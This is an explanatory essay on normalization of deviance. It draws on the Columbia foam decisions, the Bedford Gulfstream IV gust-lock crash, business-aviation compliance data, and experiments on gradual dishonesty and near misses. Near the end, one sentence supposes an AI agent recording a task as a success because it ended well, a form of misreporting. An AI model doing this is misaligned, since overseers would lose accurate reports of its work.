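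By the late 1990s, NASA's baseline for debris had moved from none to the usual amount. STS-87 returned in 1997 with 109 dents of more than an inch, and engineers classed the damage as "out-of-family". They linked it to a new chemical used to make the foam and tried fixes over nine missions. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the Board found was only the level seen on earlier flights.

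### The decision after STS-112

In October 2002, bipod foam from STS-112 gouged a hole 3 inches deep in the insulation on a ring that joined the tank to a booster. The group that reviewed launch film recommended classifying the strike as an In-Flight Anomaly. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, chaired the meeting that decided against it. He instead told the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, although the next mission, STS-113, was scheduled for November 10. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

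Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for launching STS-113 at its readiness review. He said that foam had caused no "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, that the workers were experienced, that the ramp had not changed, and that another loss of foam was no more or less likely than before. The ramp's design had in fact changed, and his last point gave no reassurance because it meant that the next tank was as likely to shed foam as earlier ones.

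NASA's headquarters safety office told the same review that there was a 99% chance of no foam loss from that area. In its calculation, the office left out the losses before 1993 and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10% per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was about 19%.

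Reviewers at the meeting objected to the phrase "not a safety-of-flight issue" and insisted on "accepted risk", which acknowledged that foam could do harm, but nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard report. Because the foam loss was classified as an action rather than an anomaly, program rules did not require Columbia's readiness review to discuss it, and the review's documents do not mention it.

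NASA was also under production pressure. It had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. A long delay to STS-113 would have endangered this goal and kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many employees reported it, and the Board believed the employees. The Board was more cautious about the STS-112 decision, writing only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" it.

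### Sixteen days in orbit

None of the launch cameras had a clear view of the foam hitting Columbia. On January 17, Bob Page, who led the film group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The US military had equipment that could take them.

Over the weekend a Boeing engineer estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Tests had validated Crater for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece of foam was 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, and because it ignored the tile's tough lower layer. For the carbon panels they used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21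 degrees, but the engineers judged that foam was too light to get through.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA and its contractors, knew how uncertain its damage estimates were, and on January 21 it agreed to seek pictures of Columbia in orbit. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, emailed his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" A contractor's manager separately requested pictures by phone that day.

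By the next morning, Hale and another manager had contacted the Defense Department to request pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. They said they did not, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers analyzing the strike. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know how good the military's pictures could be.

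The engineers learned that they had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but nobody explained what that meant. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but to get them they had to prove that it was bad. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. Caution then meant delaying a launch, whereas turning Columbia's wing toward a camera would have meant pausing some science experiments. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

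The team presented its results on January 24 to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed the uncertainties but concluded that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later McCormack summarized the results for Ham's team without the charts, though he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?" and McCormack agreed. The official minutes left out the discussion.

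The earlier flights served as precedent throughout. A flight director had emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that "we have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights" and that there was no concern about re-entry. Ham had asked for the reasoning from the STS-113 review, read it and written to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is", but she was mainly worried about what this would mean for the next launch. She had told her team that they could not do much about damage during the flight. At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether astronauts could have repaired the wing or a second shuttle could have collected them, and the Board thought such a plan might have saved the crew.

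### How much is hindsight?

The foam record was harder to read than the O-ring record. Shedding stayed fairly constant over the years, and engineers did not write increasingly worried memos about it. Five of the seven bipod foam losses happened on Columbia, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was because Columbia had carried a suitable camera more often than the other orbiters. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback had estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and attributed roughly 40% of that risk to debris. The Board conceded that Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette works only in hindsight, because a player of that game knows he may be about to die.

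But some of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. Ham called the rationale lousy eleven days before the accident. The next day she asked whether foam was too light to endanger the orbiter, and the manager responsible for that analysis replied "NO". NASA had also had a near miss in 1988, when booster debris knocked a tile off Atlantis. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under that spot, and the mission's commander believed the heat might otherwise have burned through. On that flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the day after launch.

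The data were also ambiguous partly because NASA had cut its camera teams, had not analyzed trends in foam loss, and had never tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing. Those who failed to predict the accident before launch can fairly object that they are being judged in hindsight. That is a much weaker defense for refusing the pictures, because uncertainty about the damage was the reason to take them.

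### Why studying Challenger was not enough

The Board devoted a chapter, "History as Cause", to the parallels with Challenger. Vaughan wrote most of it, according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The chapter extends her account of the O-rings to foam and compares the engineers' experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger departures. It also traces both accidents to earlier decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders, who wanted an ambitious program on a tight budget.

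Vaughan wrote most of this chapter, so its agreement with her earlier book is not independent support for her theory. The documents elsewhere in the report are better evidence, and they fit her theory only partly. She had found that NASA's managers followed their rules before Challenger. But in 2003 the Mission Management Team met five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings, and the Board concluded that NASA had "not followed its own rules and requirements on foam-shedding".

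The reforms made after 1986 had been incomplete from the start. The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office that had direct authority across NASA and was independent of the programs it checked. NASA created an office at headquarters, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it lacked that authority, and that safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programs they oversaw for funding. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

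Other pressures also weakened the safety system. A 1996 contract moved much of the safety work to a private company. The shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). In 1999, more than three years before Columbia's last flight, a team appointed by NASA correctly warned the agency's leaders that the program was using past success to justify greater risk.

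The warning did so little partly because people who knew how much NASA's reforms had changed it could believe that it had fixed the problem. NASA had also flown 87 missions since Challenger without losing a shuttle. By the test applied earlier to the first 24 flights, that record could not rule out a loss rate of about 3.4% per flight.

People also had to recognize that foam strikes fit the same pattern. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, described foam damage to an orbiter to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well his program managed risk. Someone who remembered the handling of foam as a success could study the O-rings thoroughly and still not connect them to foam.

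### An authority outside the schedule

The Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, as Warwick reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The Board wanted routine pictures of every shuttle in orbit and emergency training for mission managers that included uncertain data.

The Board's main organizational recommendation was an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical requirements and to decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In 2002 a task force had proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The Board did not think the proposal was perfect, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight.

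Under this arrangement, people with no stake in the Node 2 date would have decided how to classify the foam loss on STS-112. They could still have made the wrong decision. The 99% estimate came from a headquarters safety office, and independent reviewers can also get used to a fault, especially if they rely on the program for their data.

Foam came off the tank again in July 2005 on STS-114, the first flight after the accident, despite more than two years of work on the physical problem. This time NASA halted flights, and the next shuttle did not launch until July 2006. The halt was a clear change from the response to STS-112, but it is weak evidence that the organizational remedies worked, because NASA had also stopped flying for 32 months after Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had predicted that the extra care after an accident would "inevitably dissipate over time".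 A harder test of the remedies would be an ambiguous fault after many more safe flights.

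## Skipped flight-control checks on business jets

NASA's managers signed waivers and other formal acceptances for many of the faults they flew with, but people can also stop following a rule without any review. On the night of May 31, 2014, two experienced pilots tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, in a Gulfstream IV business jet with its flight controls still locked. The jet ran off the end of the runway and burned in a ravine, and all seven people aboard died. The pilots had skipped a required check that would have revealed the lock, as they had been doing for months.

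### The gust lock

Wind can damage the movable surfaces on a parked aircraft's wings and tail. On the Gulfstream IV, a red handle near the throttles works the gust lock, a set of hooks that hold these surfaces still. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two checklist steps that could have kept the crew from taking off with the lock on. The pilots should have released the lock before starting the engines. After starting them, one pilot should have moved the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they would go in each direction. With the lock on, these surfaces would hardly have moved.

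The pilots did neither, and the cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist before takeoff. As a backup, Gulfstream had designed a mechanical stop that should have kept the throttles from moving more than about 6 degrees when the lock was on, too little for the jet to gain much speed. On nine other Gulfstream IVs that investigators tested, the throttles moved three to four times that far. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the design after reviewing drawings, without a working test.

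The pilot in command noticed that the throttles would not go all the way forward, but he continued the takeoff. When he tried to lift the nose, he found the controls stuck and said seven times in 13 seconds that the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had rejected the takeoff within about 11 seconds of his first warning. They began braking after 10 seconds but did not cut the power for another 4.

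About 4 seconds before the braking began, one of the pilots had shut off hydraulic pressure to the controls, probably to free the lock. Some Gulfstream IV pilots used this unapproved method to avoid shutting down the engines after starting them with the lock on. It worked on a parked or slowly taxiing jet. At 150 knots, the air pressed on the elevators so hard that a pilot would have had to push the handle with about 189 pounds of force.

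### The crew's previous 175 takeoffs

The jet carried a recorder that stored flight data on a removable card. The card covered 175 takeoffs in the nine months before the accident, all by the same two pilots. They made a complete control check before 2 of those takeoffs, a partial check before 16 and no check before 157. The NTSB reports that 98% of the takeoffs lacked a complete check, although its counts come to almost 99%.

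Forgetfulness doesn't explain why the two pilots omitted the check 173 times out of 175. The "amoral calculator" account also fits poorly, because the pilots saved very little effort and were risking their own lives. The NTSB called the omissions intentional and habitual, but acknowledged that it had little hard evidence about the pilots' reasons. It suggested that when a crew repeats a check for years and never finds a fault, the check comes to seem less important. The crew may then drop it, and their usual practice moves away from the written procedure. The NTSB called this "procedural drift", a term it took from Dekker. Developers who must approve an AI agent's every action also face the problem of a repeated check coming to seem less important.

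One witness's account suggests that the change was gradual. A contract pilot who had flown with the pilot in command two or three times, several years earlier, said that the pilot in command made a complete control check before each flight. But he already worked without reading the checklist item by item, so he had nothing to remind him of anything he missed. The recorder data start too late to show when the habit of skipping the check began.

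On all 175 takeoffs, the elevators moved normally as the jet gained speed, so the pilots had no warning sign to review and wrote no justification that a later crew could cite. Earlier flights probably influenced them through habit rather than as precedents. Production pressure is also hard to find, since the crew had been waiting at the airport for almost six hours.

The pilots' deviation did not grow from flight to flight, as the accepted damage did at NASA. Skipping the check was no more dangerous on the 175th takeoff than on the first, but each unchecked takeoff was another chance for a rare mistake to go uncaught. Suppose a crew forgets to release the lock once in 1,000 flights, on average. If the pilots never check the controls, the chance that they will try to take off with the lock on at least once is about 16% over 175 flights (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵) and about 63% over 1,000 flights.

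Nobody at the company besides the two pilots could easily have noticed the skipped checks. The only other employee was the flight attendant, and the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing procedures, was one of the two. Under its manual, the company would dismiss anyone who willfully disregarded procedures. It had passed outside safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the 2012 auditors did not watch a flight because none was scheduled. At a large airline, pilots often fly with colleagues they have just met, which makes it harder for a pair to develop private habits.

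### Counting the flights that end safely

Investigators often find broken rules after a crash, but crews also break rules on flights that land safely. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49% of which involved at least one intentional departure from procedure. If investigators found such departures in half of all accidents, that alone would not show that the departures made accidents more likely. Judging the danger also requires knowing how often people break the same rule and nothing happens.

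The causal link at Bedford is clear without statistics because the check would have exposed the lock. But the NTSB could find no figures on how often other business crews skipped the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the industry's trade group, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analyzed recordings from 379 aircraft of more than 30 types, covering flights from 2013 to 2015.

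| Control check before takeoff | Bedford crew, earlier takeoffs | NBAA study |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1.1%) | 118,375 (82.3%) |
| Partial | 16 (9.1%) | 22,458 (15.6%) |
| None | 157 (89.7%) | 2,923 (2.0%) |
| Total | 175 | 143,756 |

More than one flight in six lacked a complete check. The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford pilots might not be unusual. Partial checks were common in the study, but crews rarely skipped the check entirely. A few crews could still have been like the one at Bedford. If every crew that skipped the whole check did so on 90% of its flights, about nine of the 379 aircraft would account for all 2,923 cases. NBAA did not publish a breakdown by crew, so its figures cannot show whether a few crews skipped the check habitually or many skipped it occasionally.

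The true rate across business aviation may be higher. All the data came from operators with flight data monitoring programs. Only about 1% of business operators had such programs, and those operators were probably more careful than most. But manufacturers described the check differently, so some of the partial checks may have come from unclear instructions.

NBAA mentions no accidents among these flights. But even if all 2,923 flights without any check ended safely, that would not be enough to rule out an accident rate of about 1 in 1,000, by the test applied earlier to the shuttle. No single crew flies enough to learn from its own experience that skipping the check is dangerous.

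Crews did not learn much from the Bedford accident either. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterward, although an unusually bad January 2013 had raised the earlier average. By December 2015 the share had risen again to 2.03%, the average for the whole period. The share of flights without a complete check was 17.66% up to the release of the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it.

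### Evidence from other industries

In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) looked for common patterns across high-risk industries. They searched four databases for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization" and found 147. They kept 33 that dealt with safety in fields such as healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation, and excluded papers that discussed only the space shuttle.

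One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven recurring factors:

- growing tolerance of risk
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- how an organization responds to early warnings

Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Growing tolerance of risk came up in only 3 of the healthcare papers, but in 8 of the 9 papers on energy and processing industries.

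This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. By the reviewers' count, 21 of the 33 papers relied on secondary data, and many of the papers were conceptual articles, accident reports or case studies. The search also favored authors who already thought the concept fitted their case. Few of the papers could show how often the same factors are present in workplaces where nothing goes wrong. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested. Investigators can reasonably look for its seven factors, but the review cannot establish which of them cause normalization, or how strongly.

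There are many examples of hospital staff knowingly breaking rules. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes a newborn unit where nurses took medicines from a computerized cart. Babies need small doses, so medicine was often left over. To prevent theft, a second nurse had to watch the first throw it away and then enter her own password. The nurses were busy, disliked interrupting one another and resented the suspicion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords, and each nurse entered both her own and a colleague's.

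Unlike the Bedford pilots, these nurses appeared from the record to have followed the rule, because the cart's computer showed two passwords for every disposal. The hospital could have discovered the shortcut only by watching the nurses work or asking them about it.

### Monitoring ordinary flights

Airlines and some business operators analyze data from aircraft recorders on routine flights for signs of trouble. NBAA's *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program* assigns an analyst to follow trends and check whether safety measures still work. A "gatekeeper" may interview crews about what the recorder cannot capture. This person should have no power to hire, fire or discipline anyone, so pilots have less reason to hide what happened.

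The company that operated the Bedford jet had no such program, although the jet was already recording the necessary data. A simple search of the card would have revealed the skipped checks months before the accident.

Limited evidence suggests that monitoring works. Aviation Today's *Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000) compared accident rates from a period when no US airline had a monitoring program. Foreign airlines with programs had lower rates than US airlines, which had lower rates than the world average. But airlines that chose to pay for monitoring may also have had newer aircraft or better training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the programs.

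A randomized experiment at Virgin Atlantic gives better evidence that feedback changes what pilots do, although it concerned fuel rather than safety. The market-research news site Research Live (2016) reported that the airline told all 335 of its captains about the study and randomly assigned them to four groups. Captains who received personal feedback and targets improved on various fuel-efficiency measures by 9% to 20%. Adding a donation to charity for meeting the targets made no further difference. The control group also became more efficient, perhaps because its captains knew they were being watched. If so, part of the benefit may depend on pilots remembering this, and the eight-month study was too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

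Every operator in the NBAA study had a monitoring program, yet crews left out all or part of the control check on more than a sixth of flights. Besides collecting data, an operator has to search it for the particular rule departure and then talk to the crews about it.

### When the rule is at fault

Monitoring can also enforce a bad rule more efficiently. When most people in an organization ignore a rule, Banja suggests asking whether it is necessary. The papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed often attribute departures to the procedures themselves. Some workers say they could not meet production targets if they followed every rule, and hospital staff skip barcode scans when a faulty scanner would delay a patient's medicine. Repairing the scanner would probably do more good than disciplining the staff.

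The rule about leftover medicine had a sound purpose, but following it took a second nurse away from her patients each time. A fingerprint reader would stop nurses from sharing passwords but would not give them more time, so a hospital that introduced one without changing the staffing or the procedure might push its nurses toward another shortcut.

The flight-control check is much easier to defend. It takes the crew little effort and can catch a fatal mistake, and the other protections at Bedford were weak. The handle's red paint was harder to see at night, and the throttle stop did not work as designed. The pilots could not have known that the stop was faulty, because it made no difference on flights when they had released the lock. Rasmussen described this danger in systems with several layers of defense.

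A good rule may be a poor safeguard if people often skip it. The NTSB concluded that a working throttle stop would most likely have prevented the accident, and it called for a modification to all existing Gulfstream IVs. It also argued that if crews follow procedures much less often than designers and regulators assume, the designers and regulators must either improve compliance or rely on those procedures less.

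NBAA did not study which faults a complete check would catch and a partial one would miss, so the high rate of partial checks does not show whether manufacturers should require less. A manufacturer that concluded a shorter check was safe could change the manual and give its reasons, which regulators could test. Crews who shorten the check on their own have usually seen only that the controls worked the last time they did so.

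## Experiments on gradual dishonesty and near misses

In the shuttle and business-jet cases, small departures came before a disaster, but case histories cannot show that small departures cause larger ones. Investigators seldom study groups whose small departures went no further, just as they rarely examine flights that land safely despite a skipped check. Suppose 100 employees pad their expense claims and five of them later commit serious fraud. Someone who investigates only the frauds will find padded expenses every time, although 95 of the employees went no further than padding. The other five might have committed fraud even if they had never padded a claim.

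An experiment can test whether small violations lead to larger ones by randomly choosing who gets a small opportunity to cheat before a large one. If those people cheat more on the large one than people who get only the large one, the small opportunity made a difference. Psychologists call this the slippery-slope effect. Most people expect it. In four studies, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that observers judge someone who has committed an immoral act as more likely to behave immorally in the future than to have done so in the past. A case history told as a gradual slide will therefore sound convincing whether or not the early steps led to the later ones.

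One departure could lead to the next in at least three ways. People may not notice a slow change, they may notice it but use the last step to justify the next, or they may take a lucky escape as evidence of safety.

### Approving inflated estimates

The best-known test of the first mechanism is an experiment with jars of pennies. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) recruited 76 people, mostly students, to check estimates of how much money the jars held. Each person saw 16 photographs of jars containing about $10, with an estimate below each. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

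Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both groups judged the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the abrupt group approved 24%.

Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. A computer checked one decision in ten and deducted $5 if the participant had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was this far off earned 56 cents but carried an average penalty of 50 cents, so participants had almost nothing to gain by doing it knowingly.

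In three further studies, Gino and Bazerman tried to find out whether participants had noticed the inflation. In one, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and made their own. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's averaged $10.23, so the slow rise seemed to have shifted people's judgment a little, but not close to $14. In another study, some participants received a fixed fee whatever they decided, and the gradual group still approved more inflated estimates than the abrupt group, 31% against 16%. In the last, participants earned $1 for each correct judgment and lost that dollar if they approved a false estimate. The gradual group again approved more inflated estimates, 19% against 3%.

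One result of the first study doesn't fit this explanation well. The gradual group approved only 26% of the estimates in round 11 but 61% in round 12, although the two estimates differed by a cent. For this group, the estimate rose by another 40 cents in round 11, and the estimates had already been more than 10% too high for seven rounds. People who hadn't noticed the earlier increases had no obvious reason to reject that one.

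The paper can no longer serve as evidence. Max Bazerman, one of its authors, discusses its data on a Many Co-Authors web page, *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. He reports that Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data or the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication, which repeats the original procedure with new participants. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. Although one author's disavowal is not a retraction, it leaves the hypothesis of unnoticed erosion without its main experimental support.

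According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an internal Harvard report concluded that Gino had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four other papers. Bazerman writes in his book *Inside an Academic Scandal* that she maintains her innocence.

The problem is larger than one researcher. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 test results from 99 articles. It estimated that a low share of the findings would hold up if the studies were repeated, and that many studies with unwelcome results were missing from the literature. Of the 61 articles with several test results, 11 had results that agreed more closely than chance should allow. These results are a reason for caution about all experiments on dishonesty, including those that have drawn no accusations.

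### Rising rewards for cheating

David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and two colleagues studied the second mechanism in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). They ran four experiments, including one in which 73 students solved math problems for money. According to researchers quoted by Big Think, when the reward for cheating rose over three rounds, 50% of participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. In a comparison group that could cheat only in the final round, also for $2.50 a problem, about 30% did.

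The rise from 50% to 60% is weak evidence, because the reward had grown tenfold. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, since both could earn the same amount in the last round. But the experiments were small. If each group had about 36 people, the margin of error on a 30-point difference would be about 22 points either way, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Welsh and his colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, meaning the excuses people use to avoid feeling guilty. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, gives "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as examples. Once someone accepts such an excuse, that act becomes the baseline, and they feel fine about doing something a little worse the next time. The baseline shifted in the same way when a faulty part was repeatedly approved.

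Two other explanations could account for some of the difference. Participants who cheated in the early rounds learned that nothing bad happened to them when they did, which the comparison group had no chance to learn. This would be the third mechanism. The comparison group also spent two rounds solving problems honestly, which may have strengthened its members' view of themselves as honest people. If so, part of the difference came from honest practice reducing cheating in that group, rather than from early cheating increasing it in the other.

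Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes another of the experiments, in which the researchers prevented cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. This would work whether participants had grown used to making excuses or had come to think that cheating was safe. All four experiments came from one team, so they don't independently replicate one another. The experiments make the slippery-slope effect plausible for private cheating at small stakes, but they don't establish how large it is or which mechanism produces it.

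### Lies that grow with repetition

In 2016 the neuroscientist Neil Garrett, with Tali Sharot and two others, published an experiment in which participants could lie as much as they liked from the start, rather than being split into gradual and abrupt groups. The researchers measured whether the lies grew.

The 55 participants looked at photographs of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, played by an actor, on how much money was inside. In one set of 60 trials, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, at the partner's expense. In other sets, a high guess benefited both of them, or benefited the partner at the participant's expense. In a further set, participants earned most by being honest, which showed roughly what each person believed. The researchers could therefore estimate the size of each lie without asking participants whether they had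 lied.

Lies grew over the 60 trials when they benefited the participant, but not when they cost the participant money. When the researchers averaged the lies on each trial across all 55 participants, the size of the lie correlated with the trial number at 0.66 where lying harmed the partner and 0.83 where both gained. Averaging removes most individual ups and downs, so these figures make the growth look smoother than it was for any one person.

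People hardly lied when it cost them money, so those lies had little chance to grow. The researchers ran a second experiment with 25 people, in which some lies helped only the partner and cost the participant nothing. People told these lies too, but only the selfish lies grew significantly. Boredom or a drift toward higher numbers would have affected both kinds.

Twenty-five people in the first experiment played inside a brain scanner. Their brain response to a selfish lie of a given size weakened over time in areas linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. The more sharply the response per pound of dishonesty fell from one trial to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. In a commentary on the experiment, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) explain that participants could not simply have been getting used to the rewards, because the payouts varied at random. They also rule out a general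 decline in the signal unrelated to lying.

The evidence about the brain is weaker than the evidence about behavior. A link this strong between a weaker amygdala response and a larger increase in lying would appear by chance about 2% of the time, which is not very persuasive in a sample of 25. The researchers also divided the brain response by the size of the current lie and then measured how much the next lie exceeded it, so a random dip in one lie could affect both numbers. To check their result, they paired each person's scans with someone else's behavior 1,000 times, and more than 95% of these mismatched pairings did not reproduce the pattern. However, they did not alter the amygdala's response, so the experiment cannot show that a weaker response caused larger lies. The amygdala also responds to many things besides guilt or discomfort.

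If lying becomes less unpleasant with practice, people could knowingly tell larger lies without a new excuse each time. This does not exactly match either of the first two mechanisms, but it would make the second easier because a person who feels little discomfort needs less justification.

One of Garrett's co-authors was the psychologist Dan Ariely. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, explains that a field experiment Ariely had supervised contained fabricated data. The experiment was part of a paper on honesty that the journal later retracted. The bloggers do not know who fabricated the data, and Ariely maintains his innocence. Those doubts do not bear directly on the 2016 experiment, because Garrett collected its data and analyzed them with Sharot. The second experiment repeated the main behavioral result, but the same researchers ran it. Together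 the two experiments are fair evidence that selfish lies can grow with repetition in this kind of game.

### A large bribe offered all at once

In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to commit a serious act of corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had first committed a minor one, the opposite of a slippery slope.

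Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers helped write, describes the game. A player runs a construction company and bids against a competitor for a $120,000 contract. Bids go up in steps of $10,000 to a maximum of $50,000, and the companies split the contract if they bid the same amount. A player can always at least tie by bidding the maximum, so bribing the official who runs the auction is valuable. The official can break ties in the player's favor, which gives the player the whole contract instead of half.

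In the gradual condition, the player could first invite the official to a banquet, which won the player some of the later ties. The player could then offer a free trip to Paris, which won all of them. In the abrupt condition, the player could offer only the trip.

The first study had 86 students. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt condition as in the gradual one. If 30% of the gradual group had offered the large bribe, for example, that ratio would mean about 67% of the abrupt group did. The effect appeared in all four studies, with participants online and in person, and with both imaginary and real money. Payoffs did not explain the result, since the researchers kept them the same, and neither did differences in how participants judged the acts.

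The researchers suggest that people can more easily keep a good opinion of themselves after one serious wrong than after several. A person who bribes an official once can call it a "one time thing", but someone who has already paid for a banquet needs a second excuse for the trip. On this view, having to justify each step slows people down, whereas in Welsh's account the first excuse makes the next one easier. Players may also have felt that they were finally getting what they deserved. The banquet may also have warned them that the game was about corruption, so they were on guard when the larger offer came.

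The researchers published their data and materials, so anyone can check the analysis, which is a clear advantage over the penny-jar paper. But the same team ran all four studies, and the audit's warning about dishonesty research applies here too. Nils Köbis himself warned, in comments to the Association for Psychological Science, that players made their decisions in rapid succession. Real officials and contractors may take years to get from a banquet to a holiday, and by then the banquet may seem like ordinary courtesy.

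### What remains of the slippery slope

Welsh and Köbis both tested whether an earlier, smaller wrong makes a person more likely to commit a serious one, and they got opposite results. The games differ enough that they could both be right. In the math task, people cheated privately and in the same way each time, for a little more money than before. The banquet and the trip to Paris were separate offers to another person, and each required a new decision. Until someone varies these features within a single experiment, we can only guess why the results differ.

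The contrary result rules out the claim that a gradual approach always makes serious wrongdoing more likely. It also means that stopping minor violations is not enough to protect a company, because someone with a spotless record may accept the first large bribe they are offered.

The bribery experiments do not show that gradual routes are rare or harmless. Players in the abrupt condition could go straight to the large bribe, but large departures are often not available at the start. In 1981, nobody asked NASA's engineers to accept all the booster damage they had accepted by the end of 1985, because most of it had not yet happened. They might well have refused, but neither the experiments nor the history of the boosters can show whether they would have.

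All four dishonesty papers are also harder to apply to NASA for a more basic reason, which is that their participants lied, cheated, paid bribes or signed off on false figures. By Vaughan's account, the booster engineers and their managers mostly believed what they said, so they would have had little guilt to get used to when they called a joint safe.

### Near misses that count as successes

In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published "How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk", which tested a mechanism that doesn't depend on dishonesty. They asked people to evaluate the manager of a spacecraft mission that succeeded, failed, or nearly failed but was saved by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and people rated the manager much the same after a near miss as after a success. In another task, participants who knew about earlier near misses took more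 risk.

Some of this could be reasonable, but the damage is usually much stronger evidence than the safe outcome, as it was with the shuttle's burned seals. Suppose a part is either sound or flawed, and an engineer thinks the two equally likely. A sound part is damaged on 1% of uses and a flawed one on 25%. Once damaged, either kind causes a disaster one time in ten.

| What happens on one use | Chance if the part is sound | Chance if the part is flawed |
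|---|---|---|
| Damage, but no disaster | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| Any outcome without a disaster | 99.9% | 97.5% |

Now suppose the part comes back damaged but in one piece. An engineer who records "damage, but no disaster" should conclude that the part is about 96% likely to be flawed, because that outcome is 25 times as likely with a flawed part. An engineer who records only "no disaster" should put the chance at about 49%, slightly lower than before. Both engineers are honest and calculate correctly, but the second is mildly reassured instead of alarmed because the record leaves out the damage, which is most of the evidence.

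NASA's managers often used the second method. Mulloy cited 24 successful launches, including some that had burned the seals, and Smelser cited 112 flights without serious foam damage only weeks after foam had gouged a booster. Both managers counted the damaged flights as successes, even though the damage was on record.

These records are the main reason to give the near-miss explanation more weight than the others at NASA, because they show the same reasoning in real decisions, in the words of the people who made them. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made decisions about simulated missions, with no lives or careers at stake, and one paper cannot show how strong the bias is among experienced engineers. The slippery-slope experiments have no comparable support from the shuttle program. An AI agent could make the near-miss mistake if it records a task as a success because it ended well.

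### Telling the mechanisms apart

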